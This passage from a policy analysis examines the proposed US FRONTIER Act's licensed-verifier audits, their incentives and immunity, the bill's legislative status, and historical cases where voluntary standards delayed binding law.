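| What the evaluator judges | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether its safeguards are adequate |
| Access | Records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the audit; the developer can restrict notes and copying | Unredacted records, staff and systems; the report must describe any material limits on access |
| Who hires the evaluator | The developer; pay may not depend on the result | The developer, from licensed organisations; detailed rules on conflicts of interest come later |
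| Who sees the report | The developer, then officials; the public gets a redacted version | Officials and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted version |
| After an objection | The report describes important departures and recommends improvements | The developer must reply within 14 days; imminent danger goes to the commerce secretary within 72 hours |

The verifier's task therefore goes further than the annual audits in Illinois. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether they do is a sensible question but very hard to answer, because two competent verifiers could disagree about how many medical discoveries justify a small chance of disaster, and neither could settle it with a test.

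Letting the developer choose its verifier is a weakness, because a verifier that objects too often may lose the contract to a more lenient competitor, even if no single payment depends on its findings. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

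Other parts of the bill weaken the incentive. A licensed verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter a new and risky business, but a careless verifier would then have only its licence and reputation to lose. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and fund them with a fee on developers. Officials could still choose badly, but a verifier would no longer have to please the company it was checking.

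A developer could redact trade secrets and security details from the published report, but it would have to give reasons, and officials could ask for a review of excessive redactions. The Commerce Department and the attorney general could see the full text, while the public would have to rely on others for the redacted evidence. This seems fair, given the danger of publishing security details in full.

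An objection could lead the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the danger is imminent. The suspension could last 45 days provisionally, or 90 days with a full written finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. For less urgent problems, the developer has to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a correction becomes compulsory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers and supports the bill, asked for government powers to make companies close gaps "early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

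The bill's supporters also value its flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could update their tests without a vote in Congress, and could lose their licences if their methods became obsolete. The thresholds for coverage are less flexible, because the government could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it to cover smaller models that rely on heavy inference.

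The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Those complaints deserve some weight, because giving an evaluator full access creates a new way for secrets to leak.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July, and no further action by early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to advance in September with new language on containing models.

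Trahan has since begun rewriting it. On 19 November she released a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but the full text was not public by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

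The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill. Trump could still veto whatever the new Democratic majorities pass. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Even if the July version passed quickly and became law in July 2027, some very large developers might not have to hire a verifier to inspect them until 2029. The licensing rules would be due around January 2028, and these developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence.

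### Soft standards that came before laws, and instead of them

Critics of non-binding standards worry that such standards make laws look unnecessary. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) and its co-signatories argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency will "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits.

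Some non-binding standards have clearly prepared the way for law by giving legislators a starting text that governments or companies had already accepted. The OECD adopted a non-binding recommendation on foreign bribery in 1994, and governments signed a binding convention in 1997. On AI, legislators copied the OECD's definition of an AI system, and California made safety frameworks compulsory after developers had promised them in Seoul.

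European car makers show how a voluntary promise can delay a law. In 1998 their association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The EU held off on binding limits while the promise ran. New cars still averaged about 154 grams in 2008, and the EU adopted a regulation only in 2009. The promise probably delayed binding limits by about a decade, although nobody can know whether governments would have agreed on a law in 1998. The failure was easy to see because the promise had a numerical target and a deadline. Most AI commitments have no such target, so a similar failure would be harder to prove.

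American privacy law fared worse. In 1999 the FTC advised against legislation on online privacy to give self-regulation more time. A year later it found that only about 20% of a random sample of websites at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles, and it asked Congress for a law, but the best moment for one may have passed. A new FTC chairman withdrew the request in 2001, and more than two decades later Congress had still not passed a general consumer privacy law.

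These cases suggest that a voluntary standard is less likely to delay legislation if it has a measurable target, a date for checking it, and a legislature prepared to act on the result. The Paris Call has none of these, while the Seoul commitments had a date but no legislature prepared to act.

Non-binding texts can also work against existing laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law such as Colorado's AI Act. By then Colorado had replaced the act, under pressure from a presidential order against state AI laws and lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. No court had yet ruled on the suits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) cites a privacy group's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

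A binding federal law could displace more than any voluntary standard. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. It is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Companies would get one set of rules, but if Congress set weak requirements, states could not strengthen them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, on a proposed three-year limit on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's rewrite would let states go further by making the federal rules a minimum, although courts might then have to decide which state laws are stricter.
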